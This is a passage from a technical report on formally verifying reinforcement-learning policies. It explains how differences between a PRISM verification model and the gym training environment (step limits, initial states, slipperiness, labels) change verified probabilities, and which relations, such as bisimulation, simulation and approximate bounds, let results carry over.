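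The model's constants must also match the training environment. In the collision avoidance model, `xMax` is the largest coordinate, so a 10×10 grid needs `xMax=9`. A user who entered 10 for both dimensions would check an 11×11 grid, and the expected number of steps until a collision for the policy in the 2022 paper would be 546.18 instead of 470.73.

### Initial states

A gym episode of Frozen Lake always starts in cell 0. In the PRISM version, the user sets the start position as a constant on the command line, and *MC PIA* shows how to plot results for all 16 positions. With the policy above, the success probability is 0.82 from cell 0, 0.53 from cell 6 and 0.94 from cell 14. Each figure is correct for its starting cell, but only the first applies to the gym environment.

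Many simulators draw the starting state at random. A model with a single initial state, as in the definition that Gross uses, needs an extra step to reproduce this. The bridge model begins in an artificial state, and its first transition draws a condition of 7, 8 or 9 for each bridge, with equal probability. The overall failure probability of 3.55% is therefore an average over 27 combinations of recently built or well-kept bridges. Someone responsible for a network with a bridge already in condition 4 could not use that figure, even if the rest of the model were correct. Properties with a step limit must also allow one more step than the simulator would need, to account for the extra transition.

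### Transition probabilities

Small errors in the probabilities often do little harm. *MC PIA* sets the probability of moving in the intended direction to 0.33 instead of 1/3. Solving the equations again with 0.33, and 0.335 for each sideways move, gives a success probability of 0.8222 instead of 0.8235. This rounding probably explains why the weight-space paper gives the optimum as 0.822 rather than 0.824.

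Gymnasium also lets users change how slippery the ice is. For example, the agent can move as intended with probability 3/4 and slip to each side with probability 1/8. If the verification model used these values but the training environment gave each of the three directions probability 1/3, verification would give the policy a success probability of 0.98 instead of 0.82, and a developer could wrongly conclude that the policy is nearly perfect.

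If the verification model leaves out slipperiness altogether, the agent never leaves cell 0, because the policy chooses left there and the agent is already at the left edge. It reaches the Frisbee with probability 0 and also falls into the water with probability 0. A developer who checked only the probability of falling into the water would get a perfect safety result, even though the model doesn't match the slippery lake used in training.

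Two models can agree on every probability and still update their variables in a different order. In the last year of each cycle, the bridge model resets the budget to 10 and then subtracts that year's costs, so a replacement in that year leaves 6 units for the next cycle. A simulator might well subtract first and reset afterwards, which would leave 10 and make repairs in the final year free. A policy trained in that simulator would learn to postpone its spending to that year, and in the PRISM model it would then start each new cycle short of money.

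Two models that match can stop matching after a software update. Towers and colleagues describe the Gymnasium convention that an environment gets a new version number whenever its behaviour changes. COOL-MC's documentation shows training in `FrozenLake-v0`, but the current version is `v1`. The version history describes the changes as fixes to the rewards, so the ice should behave as before. However, a PRISM file is not linked to the environment version it was written for.

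### End of episode and step limits

The verified success probability is 0.82, while the best training average is 0.56. This gap comes partly from the step limit, which is 100 steps for the 4×4 lake. Developers set the limit when they register an environment, as Farama Foundation's *Register and Make* describes.

The step limit matters because this policy is slow. The agent takes about 49 steps on average to reach the Frisbee or fall in, according to the equations for the expected number of steps, and some episodes take much longer. Gym cuts those off and gives them a reward of 0, the same as for falling in. The verification model has no step limit, so the agent can continue until it reaches the Frisbee or falls in.

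The same difference made Gym's reward threshold for Frozen Lake unattainable. The threshold is the average reward at which an environment counts as solved, and for Frozen Lake it was 0.78. OpenAI's *Revise the unattainable reward_threshold to an attainable value*, a change to the Gym source code, lowered it. The description includes a short program that computes the best possible success probability, about 0.74, by working backwards from step 100 and picking the best action for every cell and every number of steps remaining. Without the step limit, the optimum is 0.82 and a threshold of 0.78 would be attainable, but no agent can average 0.78 in the environment as registered, with its limit of 100 steps.

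The difference is even clearer on the 8×8 lake, where the top row and the last column have no holes. An agent that always pushes up in the top row drifts sideways until it reaches the top-right corner. If it always pushes right from there, it drifts up and down the last column until it reaches the goal. It can never fall in, so a model checker with no step limit would report a success probability of 1. But the trip takes 168 steps on average and gym stops the episode after 200, so many attempts would fail. In OpenAI's program, the highest success probability any policy can achieve within 200 steps is about 0.91.

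Exploration is the other likely cause of the low training score. A random action can move the agent in the one direction the policy was avoiding, and in most cells there is a hole in that direction. If the policy above takes a tenth of its actions at random, the lowest rate used in training, its success probability falls from 0.82 to about 0.42, even without a step limit. The exploration rate may have stayed above a tenth for much of the training. It started at 1 and was multiplied by 0.99999 at each update. If it was updated once per step, it would have reached the minimum after about 230,000 steps. If it was updated once per episode, more than a third of the actions would still have been random at the end of the 100,000 episodes.

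The 0.56 is also the best of many 100-episode averages, so it overstates how well the agent usually did. An agent with a true success rate of 0.42 could easily have one stretch that good in 100,000 episodes. It would be hard to say how much of the gap each cause explains, because random moves can also make an episode longer and so push it over the limit. A fairer comparison would run the network in gym without exploration and check the bounded property ◇≤100 on the PRISM model.

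The step limit can affect what the agent learns as well as how it scores. Towers and colleagues point out that the original OpenAI Gym did not clearly separate termination from truncation. A learning algorithm that treats reaching the step limit the same as falling into a hole will underestimate the value of cells where episodes were cut off.

Sometimes the verification model has the deadline. The bridge study computes the probability that a bridge "eventually" fails, but its model ends after 20 years, so later failures do not count. The policy seems to have learned this. Failure probability doubled in the experiment with the altered year, which suggests that the network does less maintenance when the year it is given is near the end. The model leaves out any later failures this causes, but the bridges would still have to carry traffic in year 21.

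Steps may also differ in length between the two models. The platelet study reports a 2.9% probability of running out of stock within 200 steps. If each of the model's two daily phases takes one step, this covers 100 days. In a simulator that advances a whole day per step, the same period would take 100 steps. The step limit strongly affects the result, since at a constant rate, a risk of 2.9% per 200 steps adds up to about 25% over 2,000 steps.

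The models must also match in what happens after an episode ends. The PRISM lake has 17 states and the gym lake has 16, because the PRISM version moves to an additional state when the episode is over. *MC PIA* warns that its training simulator stops at terminal states and never carries out their transitions. If a modeller forgot to end the episode at a hole, so that the agent could walk out again, the probability of falling into the water would still be right, since it depends only on what happens before the first fall, but the probability of reaching the Frisbee could be too high.

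### Hidden variables and dependence on history

A gym environment does not have to show the agent its full state. Towers and colleagues describe an environment as roughly a partially observable MDP, in which the agent receives an observation drawn from a distribution that depends on the state. The observation may leave out variables or contain noise. COOL-MC's state map gives the policy one fixed input for each state, so it cannot reproduce this noise.

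The bridge study has this problem because its model assumes that every inspection rating is correct. On real bridges, inspectors who look at the same component can give ratings several points apart, and routine inspections often miss corrosion inside the structure. Gross made this assumption deliberately because data for modeling inspection errors rarely exist. The 3.55% is therefore the failure probability of a policy that always receives the true condition of every bridge. If ratings were sometimes too high, the same policy could postpone repairs it would otherwise make.

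Time can also be a hidden variable. In Frozen Lake, the agent observes only its position, but the environment also counts steps. With 100 steps left, the slow, safe route may be best, while with only a few left, a risky move may be the only chance. OpenAI's program therefore stores a separate action for each time step. A network that receives only the cell number has to output the same action in both cases.

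*Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) extends the check to policies that choose actions at random, but requires the learning algorithm and the environment together to have the Markov property. A policy that remembers earlier observations usually violates this requirement.

Networks for video games often receive the last few frames stacked together, because a single image does not show which way an object is moving. Suppose a collision avoidance policy was trained on the current and previous positions of the obstacles, but the PRISM state contains only the current ones. A state map could fill the gap by entering the current positions twice. The network would still run, but its input would be the same as if the obstacles never moved. The policy could behave much worse with this input than it did in training, and the verified collision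 probability would describe that behaviour.

Recurrent networks, which carry an internal memory from one step to the next, can fail less predictably. COOL-MC follows one branch of the model to its end before exploring the others. Without a reset, the network's memory at each query would come from the state the tool visited just before, which may be on a different branch. In that case, the recorded action would be a response to a sequence of events that could never happen. Changing the order in which the tool explores successors could therefore change the verified probability. Resetting the memory before each query would make the result reproducible, but the chain would then describe a policy that treats every step as its first.

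### Meaning of the labels

Even if the two models behave identically, the property may refer to the wrong event. In the smart grid benchmark, a controller balances energy production against consumption. Too much energy in the network shuts down production, which may lead to a blackout. The documentation's training command tracks the probability of a blackout within 1,000 steps, but the verification command computes the probability of too much energy, which is 0.99. In the 2022 paper, the blackout probability is 0.02 over the same number of steps. These figures come from models of different sizes, so they do not contradict each other, but a reader who took both labels to mean "the grid fails" would draw opposite conclusions.

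Labels can also stand in for something that is hard to express in the model. Blood banks want to avoid throwing away expired platelets. The platelet study verifies the probability that the inventory becomes full (1.1% within 200 steps) and describes this as potential wastage. A full store makes waste more likely, but a few units can expire when the store is half empty, and a full store can empty again before anything expires. The 1.1% and a simulator's count of expired units therefore measure different events.

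The additional end state in Frozen Lake is likely to cause confusion. According to the prompt for language models, falling into the water ends the episode in state 16. If the Frisbee cell also leads to state 16, as it would in a model with a single end state, then labelling state 16 as water would mean that any policy that always finishes reaches "water" with probability 1. The correct label marks the four holes.

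### Why different rewards do not affect the check

Rewards can differ between the two models without making a verified probability wrong. For any state where the outcome is still open, the probability x(s) of reaching the goal satisfies

x(s) = Σ Tr(s, σ(s), s′) · x(s′),

where the sum runs over all next states s′ and σ(s) is the action that the model carries out. No reward appears in this equation. The Frozen Lake calculation used only the map, the policy and the slip probabilities, and its result would be the same if the Frisbee were worth 1 point or 1,000.

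Rewards matter before verification, because they determine which policy the agent learns. By default, Frozen Lake gives 1 for reaching the Frisbee and 0 for everything else, so an agent that falls in gets the same reward as one that never arrives. Gymnasium lets users change this. If the penalty for falling in is 5, the policy above earns 14/17 − 5 × 3/17 = −1/17 on average, ignoring discounting and the step limit. An agent that stays in the top row and always pushes up earns 0, which is better. A well-trained agent would therefore learn to stay there, and the model checker would correctly report that it never falls in and never reaches the Frisbee.

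A wrong setting can have the same kind of effect. COOL-MC treats the numbers in a PRISM model as penalties unless the user sets `reward_flag=1`. With the default setting, an agent retrained on the PRISM lake would learn to avoid the Frisbee. The check would correctly report a low probability for that policy, and the cause would be a real fault in the training.

This only holds for properties about probabilities. If a user asks for an expected total, such as the average maintenance cost over 20 years, Storm adds up the rewards or costs in the verification model, so these have to match as well.

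## What relation lets a verified result carry over to the training environment?

A verified result carries over if the policy's probability of meeting the requirement in the training environment is the same as in the verification model, or within a known range. These probabilities come from two Markov chains, the induced chain that Storm checks and the chain that results from running the same policy in the simulator, with the simulator's distribution T(s, a) in place of Tr. Usually nobody writes this second chain down, but it exists as long as everything that affects the next step counts as part of the simulator's state.

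The table lists the main relations between such models, roughly from the strictest to the loosest.

| Relation | What has to match | What carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Identity up to renaming | Every state and transition, one to one | Every property, in both directions |
| Probabilistic bisimulation | Labels, and probabilities of moving between groups of states | Every PCTL property, in both directions |
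| MDP homomorphism | The same, but actions may have different names in different states | Optimal values, and a given policy's values if it acts alike on merged states |
| Probabilistic simulation | One model has a match for every step of the other | Bounds, from the covering model to the covered one |
| Approximate relations | Probabilities, up to a small error | Probabilities over a limited number of steps, with a margin |

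### Identity up to renaming

Two models are identical up to renaming if their states pair off one to one, paired states have the same labels, and every transition has the same probability as its counterpart. For example, a Frozen Lake model that numbers its cells down the columns is identical to the gym version up to renaming, provided the state map converts one numbering to the other.

Separately written models are rarely this similar. Even the PRISM version of Frozen Lake has 17 states where gym has 16.

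### Probabilistic bisimulation

Larsen and Skou (1989), in *Bisimulation Through Probabilistic Testing (Preliminary Report)*, introduced a relation that allows the models to differ in size. Katoen (2018), in *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems*, states it for Markov chains. Divide the states into classes. The division is a probabilistic bisimulation if any two states s and t in the same class satisfy two conditions:

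- They have the same labels, L(s) = L(t).
- For every class C, P(s, C) = P(t, C), where P(s, C) is the total probability of moving from s to a state in C.

Two models are bisimilar if their pooled states can be divided in this way and each class has the same total initial probability in both models.

For example, take the four-state sepsis model with the policy that picks a0, and suppose the simulator also records whether it is day or night. It then has two versions of state 1:

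| Model | State | Next states and probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Verification model | 0 | state 1: 0.7; survival: 0.3 |
| Verification model | 1 | survival: 0.8; death: 0.2 |
| Simulator | 0 | state 1-day: 0.5; state 1-night: 0.2; survival: 0.3 |
| Simulator | 1-day | survival: 0.8; death: 0.2 |
| Simulator | 1-night | survival: 0.8; death: 0.2 |

The two start states form one class, the three versions of state 1 form another, and the survival states and death states form one class each. Both start states move to the class of state 1 with probability 0.7 and to the survival class with probability 0.3, so the models are bisimilar. The survival probability is 0.86 in both models.

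If the patient instead survives from state 1-night with probability 0.7 and dies with probability 0.3, and nothing else changes, that state can no longer be in the same class as state 1. The start states then no longer match either, because the probability of moving to the class of state 1 is 0.7 in the verification model and 0.5 in the simulator. The simulator's survival probability is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.3 = 0.84. A requirement that the survival probability be at least 0.85 would hold in the verification model but fail in the simulator.

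According to Katoen, two states of a Markov chain are bisimilar if and only if they satisfy the same PCTL formulas. His proof for reachability uses the system of equations that a model checker solves, which normally has one unknown per state. One unknown per bisimulation class is enough, because the equation for a state s only needs P(s, C), the probability of moving from s into each class C. Giving every state the value of its class also solves the original equations, which have only one solution once the states that can't reach the goal are set to 0. All states in a class therefore have the same probability of reaching the goal.

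The theorem also implies that two states are not bisimilar if even one formula holds in one and fails in the other. Katoen notes that very simple formulas are enough, ones that only set upper limits on the probability of what happens in the next step. In the example, "the next state is death with probability at most 0.2" holds in state 1 and fails in the changed state 1-night.

Bisimulation can be stricter than a requirement needs. If patients survived with probability 0.9 from state 1-day and 0.55 from state 1-night, the overall survival probability would again be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.55 + 0.3 = 0.86. The verified survival probability would still be correct, although the models would not be bisimilar and would differ in other properties, such as the probability of ever being in a state with a high immediate risk of death.

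In the PRISM model of Frozen Lake, an agent that falls into a hole then moves to an unlabelled end state. If we treat gym's hole as a state that loops on itself, the two holes don't match, because gym's keeps the label "water" in the next step and PRISM's loses it. But the probability of ever falling in doesn't depend on what happens after the first fall. We can remove the mismatch by making the holes and the Frisbee cell loop on themselves in both models before comparing them.

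The step limit can't be removed in this way, because it changes whether the agent reaches the Frisbee. With gym's limit of 100 steps, the two lakes match for the first 100 steps and differ after that. A result about reaching the Frisbee within 100 steps (◇≤100) therefore carries over, but a result about reaching it eventually (◇) does not.

### Labels, starting states and the policy

Related states must have the same labels, so both programs must define a label such as "failure" in the same way. In the sepsis study, Gross derives some labels from the state map, so an error in that map can give both the policy a wrong input and the state a wrong label.

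The starting states must also correspond. For a simulator that starts in a random state, Katoen's condition on the initial distribution is the right condition to use. The bridge model from the previous section draws the starting conditions in its first transition, so it satisfies this condition only if the comparison starts after that transition.

Finally, the policy must act the same way in related states. The bisimulation example assumed this by fixing a0 in both models. The usual definition of bisimulation for MDPs requires related states to have the same probability of moving to each class under every action. Even when two MDPs satisfy this definition, a policy's result may still not carry over, because the policy may act differently in related states.

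Suppose the time of day has no effect on patients in the simulator, but the network receives it as an input. In the start state, the network picks a0 by day and a1 at night. The verification model has no time of day, so the state map always gives the network "day", and the verified survival probability is 0.86. If half the patients arrive at night, the survival probability in the simulator is 0.5 × 0.86 + 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.59. The simulator and the verification model are bisimilar MDPs with the same best possible survival probability, 0.86, but the verified probability for this network is 27 percentage points too high.

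### Homomorphisms

Reinforcement learning researchers often use a related notion, the MDP homomorphism of Ravindran and Barto. *Continuous MDP Homomorphisms and Homomorphic Policy Gradient* (2022) gives the definition. A homomorphism from a detailed MDP to a smaller one consists of a function f, which maps states to states, and a function g_s for each state s, which maps the actions in s to actions of the smaller model. Every state and action of the smaller model must be the image of at least one in the detailed model. The rewards must agree, and so must the transition probabilities:

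P̄(f(s), g_s(a), f(s′)) = Σ P(s, a, s″),

where P̄ belongs to the smaller model and the sum runs over all states s″ with f(s″) = f(s′). In words, the smaller model's probability of moving to a state is the detailed model's probability of moving to any of the states merged into it.

Because the action map g_s depends on the state, a homomorphism can use symmetries that ordinary bisimulation can't. In a corridor with the goal in the middle, for example, going right from the left end is equivalent to going left from the right end, so a homomorphism can fold the corridor in half and map both actions to a single action, "towards the goal". *Plannable Approximations to MDP Homomorphisms* (2020) describes homomorphisms as a generalisation of the map that a bisimulation induces.

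The best-known result is that an optimal policy for the smaller model is still optimal when lifted to the detailed model. In each detailed state, the lifted policy chooses among the actions that correspond to the original policy's choice. If several actions correspond, Ravindran and Barto divide the probability equally among them. *Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions* (2023) cites this theorem and a later extension, which shows that lifting preserves the value of any policy, optimal or not.

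Developers usually work in the opposite direction, training a network in a detailed simulator and then checking it on a smaller model. That network may not be the lifted version of any policy on the smaller model, and the network that responds to the time of day is not. According to *Performance Guarantees for Homomorphisms Beyond Markov Decision Processes* (2018), a homomorphism preserves optimal values, but it preserves an arbitrary policy's values exactly only if the policy also meets a "policy uniformity condition", which requires it to act the same way in states that the map merges.

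Homomorphisms also compare rewards, not labels. Using one for a reachability property means replacing the original rewards with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal for the first time and 0 for everything else, with no discounting. The expected total reward is then the probability of reaching the goal, and the condition on rewards ensures that the goals in the two models correspond.

### Why only the states that the policy reaches matter

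A policy's success probability depends only on the states it can reach from the start and the action it takes in each, so the relation has to hold only for those states and actions. For example, if a1 killed every patient in the simulator, a policy that always picks a0 would still have a survival probability of 0.86.

In Frozen Lake, 11 of the 16 cells are neither holes nor the Frisbee, and each offers four actions, which makes 44 combinations of cell and action. The policy from the previous section visits all 11 cells but uses only one action in each, so the two models have to match on only 11 combinations. The policy never reaches cells 7, 11 and 12, so the models need not agree that these are holes. The reduction is larger for a policy that visits only a small part of the state space, as the taxi policy does.

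A developer can start from the initial states and follow the policy in both models, without knowing in advance which states the policy reaches in the simulator. If the simulator ever moves to a state with no counterpart, the probabilities already fail to match in the state it came from. But the relation holds only for this policy. The developer has to repeat the comparison after further training, because the policy may reach new states or choose new actions.

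Comparing the full MDPs can also be too strict because bisimulation can distinguish states that satisfy the same PCTL formulas. *Bisimulations Meet PCTL Equivalences for Probabilistic Automata* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with two states that each lead to three possible outcomes. The first state has two actions, with outcome probabilities (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). The second has the same two actions and a third, with probabilities (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). The third action doesn't change the highest or lowest probability of any set of outcomes, so the two states satisfy the same PCTL formulas. They are not bisimilar, however, because no mixture of the first two actions gives (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). This difference between bisimulation and PCTL equivalence doesn't occur in Markov chains, which have no choice of actions.

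*Homomorphic Mappings for Value-Preserving State Aggregation in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) takes a similar approach, defining homomorphisms on the Markov chain that a policy induces rather than on the whole MDP.

### When one model covers the other

Often an exact match is out of reach, but an engineer can build a verification model that allows everything the simulator does and possibly more. Segala and Lynch's probabilistic simulation makes this precise. (Here "simulation" is the name of a mathematical relation and has nothing to do with simulators.)

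In Song and colleagues' definition, a state r simulates a state s if they have the same labels and r can match every transition of s, possibly by choosing at random among its own transitions. Two transitions match if their probabilities can be divided into portions and paired so that, in each pair, the state reached from r in turn simulates the state reached from s.

In the changed sepsis example, the simulator has survival probabilities of 0.8 in state 1-day and 0.7 in state 1-night, while the verification model has only one state 1. We can give that state two options, with survival probabilities 0.8 and 0.7, and have the model checker consider every way of choosing between them. The new model covers the simulator because the first option matches the day patients and the second matches the night patients.

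The probability of death is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 if the second option applies to everyone and 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 if the first does. The simulator's value is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.16, which lies between the two. In general, for properties of the labels along a path, the simulator's probability is never below the covering model's minimum or above its maximum, because the simulator's chain corresponds to one way of making the choices in the covering model.

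| Requirement | Covering model | Simulator | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death with probability at most 0.25 | holds for every choice | holds | The proof carries over |
| Death with probability at most 0.18 | fails for some choices | holds | The counterexample is spurious |
| Death with probability at most 0.10 | fails for every choice | fails | The violation is real |

A safety proof must show that nothing the system does leads to failure too often, so it needs a covering model, or over-approximation, which includes everything the system can do. The proof doesn't apply to any behaviour the verification model leaves out, which is why the Frozen Lake model without slipperiness gave a misleading safety result.

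However, a counterexample from the covering model may be spurious, meaning that it uses behaviour that never occurs in the simulator. In the example, the covering model reaches 0.21 only by treating every patient as a night patient, which can't happen in the simulator. If a model instead leaves out some of the simulator's behaviour and adds none, every counterexample is real, but a property proved on the model may fail in the simulator.

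Results don't generally carry over from the covered model to the covering one. Song and colleagues give the example of a state that always moves to one target and a second state that has a choice between that target and another. The second state simulates the first, but "reach the target with probability 1" holds only for the first.

Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used over-approximation to check neural networks in environments with continuous states. They divided the continuous space into finitely many abstract states and proved that, for any fixed number of steps, the highest failure probability in the abstract model is an upper bound on the true one. An abstract state counts as a failure if it contains any original failure state. This is cautious, but the labels no longer agree exactly, so a lower bound doesn't carry over.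 They also found that simple ways of building the abstract model gave bounds too high to be useful.

A covering model can also allow a range of probabilities for each transition, as *Specification and refinement of probabilistic processes* (Jonsson and Larsen, 1991) proposed. Interval MDPs, discussed later with abstraction of the environment, are one example.

### When the probabilities nearly match

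The probabilities in a verification model are usually estimated or rounded, so an exact relation fails at almost every state. How far a verified result carries over then depends on how much a small error in each step can change it.

Let f map each simulator state to its counterpart in the verification model. Suppose the policy acts the same way in both states, and the two models start in corresponding states. For each simulator state the policy reaches, the verification model gives one distribution over the next verification state, and the simulator gives another after applying f. Suppose the total variation distance between them, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of states, is never more than e.

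The error after H steps follows from an argument known as coupling, in which we imagine running both chains side by side:

1. If two distributions are at most e apart, they overlap in at least 1 − e of their probability. We can therefore draw the two next states jointly so that they correspond with probability at least 1 − e, while each chain still follows its own distribution.
2. As long as the states correspond, the policy takes the same action in both, and the same argument applies to the next step.
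3. The chains therefore correspond throughout the first H steps with probability at least (1 − e)^H.
4. If they do, they pass through the same labels, so any event defined by those labels happens in both or in neither.

The probability of any such event within H steps therefore differs between the models by at most

1 − (1 − e)^H.

With e = 0.001, the bound is 0.095 for H = 100 and 0.63 for H = 1,000. It approaches 1 as H grows, so it gives no useful limit over an unbounded horizon. Suppose a robot stays safe forever in the verification model but crashes with probability 0.001 in each step in the simulator. The models differ by only 0.001 per step, but the probability of an eventual crash is 0 in the verification model and 1 in the simulator. Within H steps, the crash probabilities differ by exactly 1 − 0.999^H, which equals the bound, so no tighter general bound is possible.

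A more useful version of the bound applies to episodes that end, because the two chains can't drift apart once they have reached corresponding end states. The probability that they ever drift apart is then at most e times the average number of steps in an episode. If that average is finite, this gives a bound even for "eventually" properties.

The bounds can be much larger than the actual difference. The Frozen Lake model that uses 0.33 instead of 1/3 has an error of up to 1/300 per step. The first bound is 0.28 over 100 steps, and the second is 0.16 with an average episode of about 49 steps, but the actual difference in success probability is 0.0013. The bounds assume that every error shifts the result in the same direction and that one wrong step decides the episode, whereas an agent in Frozen Lake can often recover after slipping the wrong way.

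This is a serious limitation for rare events, which are one of the main reasons to use a model checker. If Storm computes a crash probability of 1 in 100,000 within 100 steps and e is 0.001, the bound only guarantees that the simulator's crash probability is below about 9.5%. To guarantee that it is at most 2 in 100,000, e would have to be about one in ten million.

#### Discounted values

Reinforcement learning has a similar result for discounted rewards, known as the simulation lemma and due to Kearns and Singh. Discounting multiplies a reward received after t steps by γ^t, where γ is a number slightly below 1. In a common form of the lemma, if rewards lie between 0 and R and are the same in both models, a policy's values differ by at most

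γeR / (1 − γ)².

Unlike the coupling bound, this bound stays finite over an unbounded horizon, because discounting gives late steps little weight. If the only reward is 1, given once for reaching a certain state, values can't exceed 1, and the same argument gives the smaller bound γe / (1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and e = 0.001, this is 0.099, close to the coupling bound for 100 steps.

But two models can give a policy similar discounted values and very different failure probabilities. In the robot example, if a crash has a value of 1, the discounted value of crashing is 0 in the verification model and about 0.09 in the simulator. These values are consistent with the lemma, but the robot never crashes in the verification model and is certain to crash eventually in the simulator.

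#### Bisimulation metrics

A single e for all states doesn't reflect where the errors are or how often the policy gets there. Bisimulation metrics account for both. They give each pair of states a distance, which is 0 if the states are bisimilar. Desharnais and colleagues developed these metrics for labelled Markov processes, and Ferns, Panangaden and Precup developed them for MDPs.

For states s and t in two labelled Markov chains, we can define the distance d(s, t) as 1 if their labels differ. Otherwise, it is γ times the average distance between their next states, paired to make that average as small as possible. With γ = 1, the probabilities of eventually reaching a given label from s and from t differ by at most d(s, t).

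In the changed sepsis example, the distance between survival and death is 1. The transitions from state 1 and state 1-night differ in 0.1 of their probability, so the distance between these states is 0.1. The distance between state 1 and state 1-day is 0. The simulator goes to state 1-night with probability 0.2, so the distance between the start states is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, which equals the difference between the survival probabilities of 0.86 and 0.84. The coupling bound with e = 0.1 and two steps would be 0.19.

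The metric is much more accurate here because it counts the error only for the patients it affects. But computing the metric requires the transition probabilities of both models, and a gym environment provides only samples.

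## Can one model serve for both training and verification?

A developer can avoid comparing two sets of transition probabilities by generating the training environment from the verification model. `reset` then sets the model's variables to their initial values, and `step` draws the next state from the model's distribution for the current state and action. In the four-state sepsis model, for example, `step` with action a0 in state 0 leads to state 1 with probability 0.7 and to survival with probability 0.3. Storm uses the same probabilities, so the training environment and the verification model are identical up to renaming, provided that the environment and Storm interpret the modelling language in the same way.

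COOL-MC uses one model for both training and verification unless the user supplies a gym environment. According to the 2022 paper *COOL-MC*, only the PRISM model is required, and a wrapper gives it the gym interface. The wrapper's simulator works from the text of the model. It stores the current values of the variables, finds the guarded commands that these values allow, and samples an outcome of the command the agent picks. It never builds the full MDP, so an agent can train even when the MDP would not fit in memory.

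Even with a single file, training and verification can differ if the user sets different constants for each, as seems to have happened in the collision avoidance benchmark. The PRISM file also doesn't include a step limit used in training, unless the modeller adds a step counter.

In the weight-space paper, Gross used no training environment. Gross prompted a language model to study the guards, updates and labels of the PRISM code, choose the best action for each region of the state space, and write network weights that produce those actions. Storm then checked the network on the same PRISM model. The state map and the action map can still be wrong, but there is no second set of dynamics to match.

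### MoGym: training and checking on a JANI model

MoGym, a toolbox from 2022, generates gym environments from models in the JANI format. A JANI model is a network of automata with variables. Each automaton has locations and edges, and each edge leads from one location to one or more others with given probabilities. Edges in different automata can share a label, and the automata then take those edges together.

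The agent controls one automaton. Suppose a second automaton has an edge labeled α that always leads to the goal and an edge labeled β that leads there with probability 0.2. If the agent's automaton also has edges labeled α and β, the agent's choice between them also determines which edge the second automaton takes.

The user decides how the agent interacts with the model:

- **Actions:** the agent picks an edge by its index or by its label.
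- **Observations:** the agent receives the global variables, the global variables and its own automaton's local variables, or all variables. The default is the global variables only.

These options define the action map and the state map. MoGym offers the same options for checking a policy, and the user has to choose the same ones for checking as for training.

MoGym also uses the same definition of success in training and verification, because it bases the rewards on the property that it later checks, which has the form φ U ψ. The user sets one reward for reaching a state that satisfies ψ, one for violating φ or getting stuck before then, one for any other decision, and one for picking an unavailable edge.

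To check the policy, MoGym uses deep statistical model checking. The policy picks an edge whenever the agent's automaton has a choice, which gives a Markov chain once the other automata's choices are also settled. A simulator runs this chain many times and counts how often it reaches the goal. The user chooses an error size ε and a probability δ, and the method guarantees that

P(error > ε) < δ.

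MoGym's developers used ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, so each estimate is within one percentage point of the true value with 95% confidence. By Hoeffding's inequality, ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) runs are enough, or about 18,400 here.

This number doesn't depend on the size of the model, and the simulator doesn't have to store the state space. But estimating the probability of a rare event requires a much smaller ε. With ε = 1/100,000, the same formula gives about 18 billion runs.

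The developers tried MoGym on four benchmarks. The percentages are probabilities of reaching the goal.

| Benchmark | Task | Training time | Best trained network | Best possible policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cdrive.2 | Drive through a city without an accident | about 1 minute | 86.57% | 86.45% |
| Racetrack | Steer a vehicle to the goal without crashing | about 22 minutes | 97.30% | 99.99% |
| elevators | Move coins to a given level with lifts that can fall | training failed | – | – |
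| firewire_dl | Elect a leader in a network protocol | training failed | – | – |

The network for cdrive.2 seems to beat the best possible policy because its figure is an estimate from samples, and the difference is well within the allowed error. If the developers picked the network with the highest estimate, that choice would also favour a network whose estimate was slightly too high.

They checked copies of the network saved every 1,000 training episodes. On both successful benchmarks, the average return rose and then stayed fairly steady, while the probability of reaching the goal kept fluctuating. On Racetrack, some copies were close to optimal and others reached the goal only about 20% of the time. One likely reason is that the return was averaged over 500 episodes, during which the network kept changing, whereas each check covered a single copy. A developer who relied on the return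 could easily have deployed a copy that rarely reached the goal.

On elevators and firewire_dl, the agent sometimes reached the goal during training, but the network did not generalise. The developers suspect that the action space is the cause, because many actions in JANI models exist mainly to synchronise automata and may be a poor set of choices to learn from. A model that works well for analysis can therefore be a bad training environment.

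#### Choices that the agent does not control

Other automata may also contain choices. MoGym gives every remaining option the same probability and warns the user about this. Suppose another driver at a crossing can stop or go, the model gives no probabilities for these options, and the agent's car crashes if the other driver goes. MoGym would estimate the crash probability at 0.5, while a model checker that considered every way of resolving the choice would report a range from 0 to 1.

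Since training uses the same rule, the 0.5 would be right for the training environment. But the model contains no evidence for that probability. Modellers often leave a choice open because they don't know how likely each option is, and a policy trained against a driver who goes half the time may not suit a driver who always goes.

### Environments from planning languages

Researchers in automated planning also describe problems in formal languages, and several tools turn these descriptions into gym environments. *MDP environments for the OpenAI Gym* (Kirsch, 2017) presents a simple early version, a Python framework in which users declare the transitions and rewards of a small MDP. Kirsch intended it partly for testing learning algorithms, because bugs are hard to find in complicated environments.

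*PDDLGym* (Silver and Chitnis, 2020) generates environments from the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which describes a problem through operators with preconditions and effects. An operator can differ from an agent's action. In Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes, the "move" operator has four parameters: the player, the current cell, the next cell and the direction. The player chooses only the direction, and the other three follow from that choice and the state. PDDL has no way to mark which parameters the agent chooses, so someone has to specify them before the environment has a sensible action space.

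The tool also needs rules for cases the description doesn't cover. If an action satisfies no operator's preconditions, PDDLGym leaves the state unchanged by default. If the probabilities of an operator's effects don't add up to 1, PDDLGym adds an outcome in which nothing happens.

*pyRDDLGym* (Taitler, Gimelfarb and colleagues, 2022) uses RDDL, a language for specifying the probability distribution of each variable's next value. RDDL can also describe observations that differ from the state, including noisy ones. By default, pyRDDLGym replaces an invalid action with a default value and prints a warning. Taitler and colleagues had to extend RDDL because it allowed only fixed-length episodes, whereas gym episodes can end early. A tool written for the original RDDL would not support early endings.

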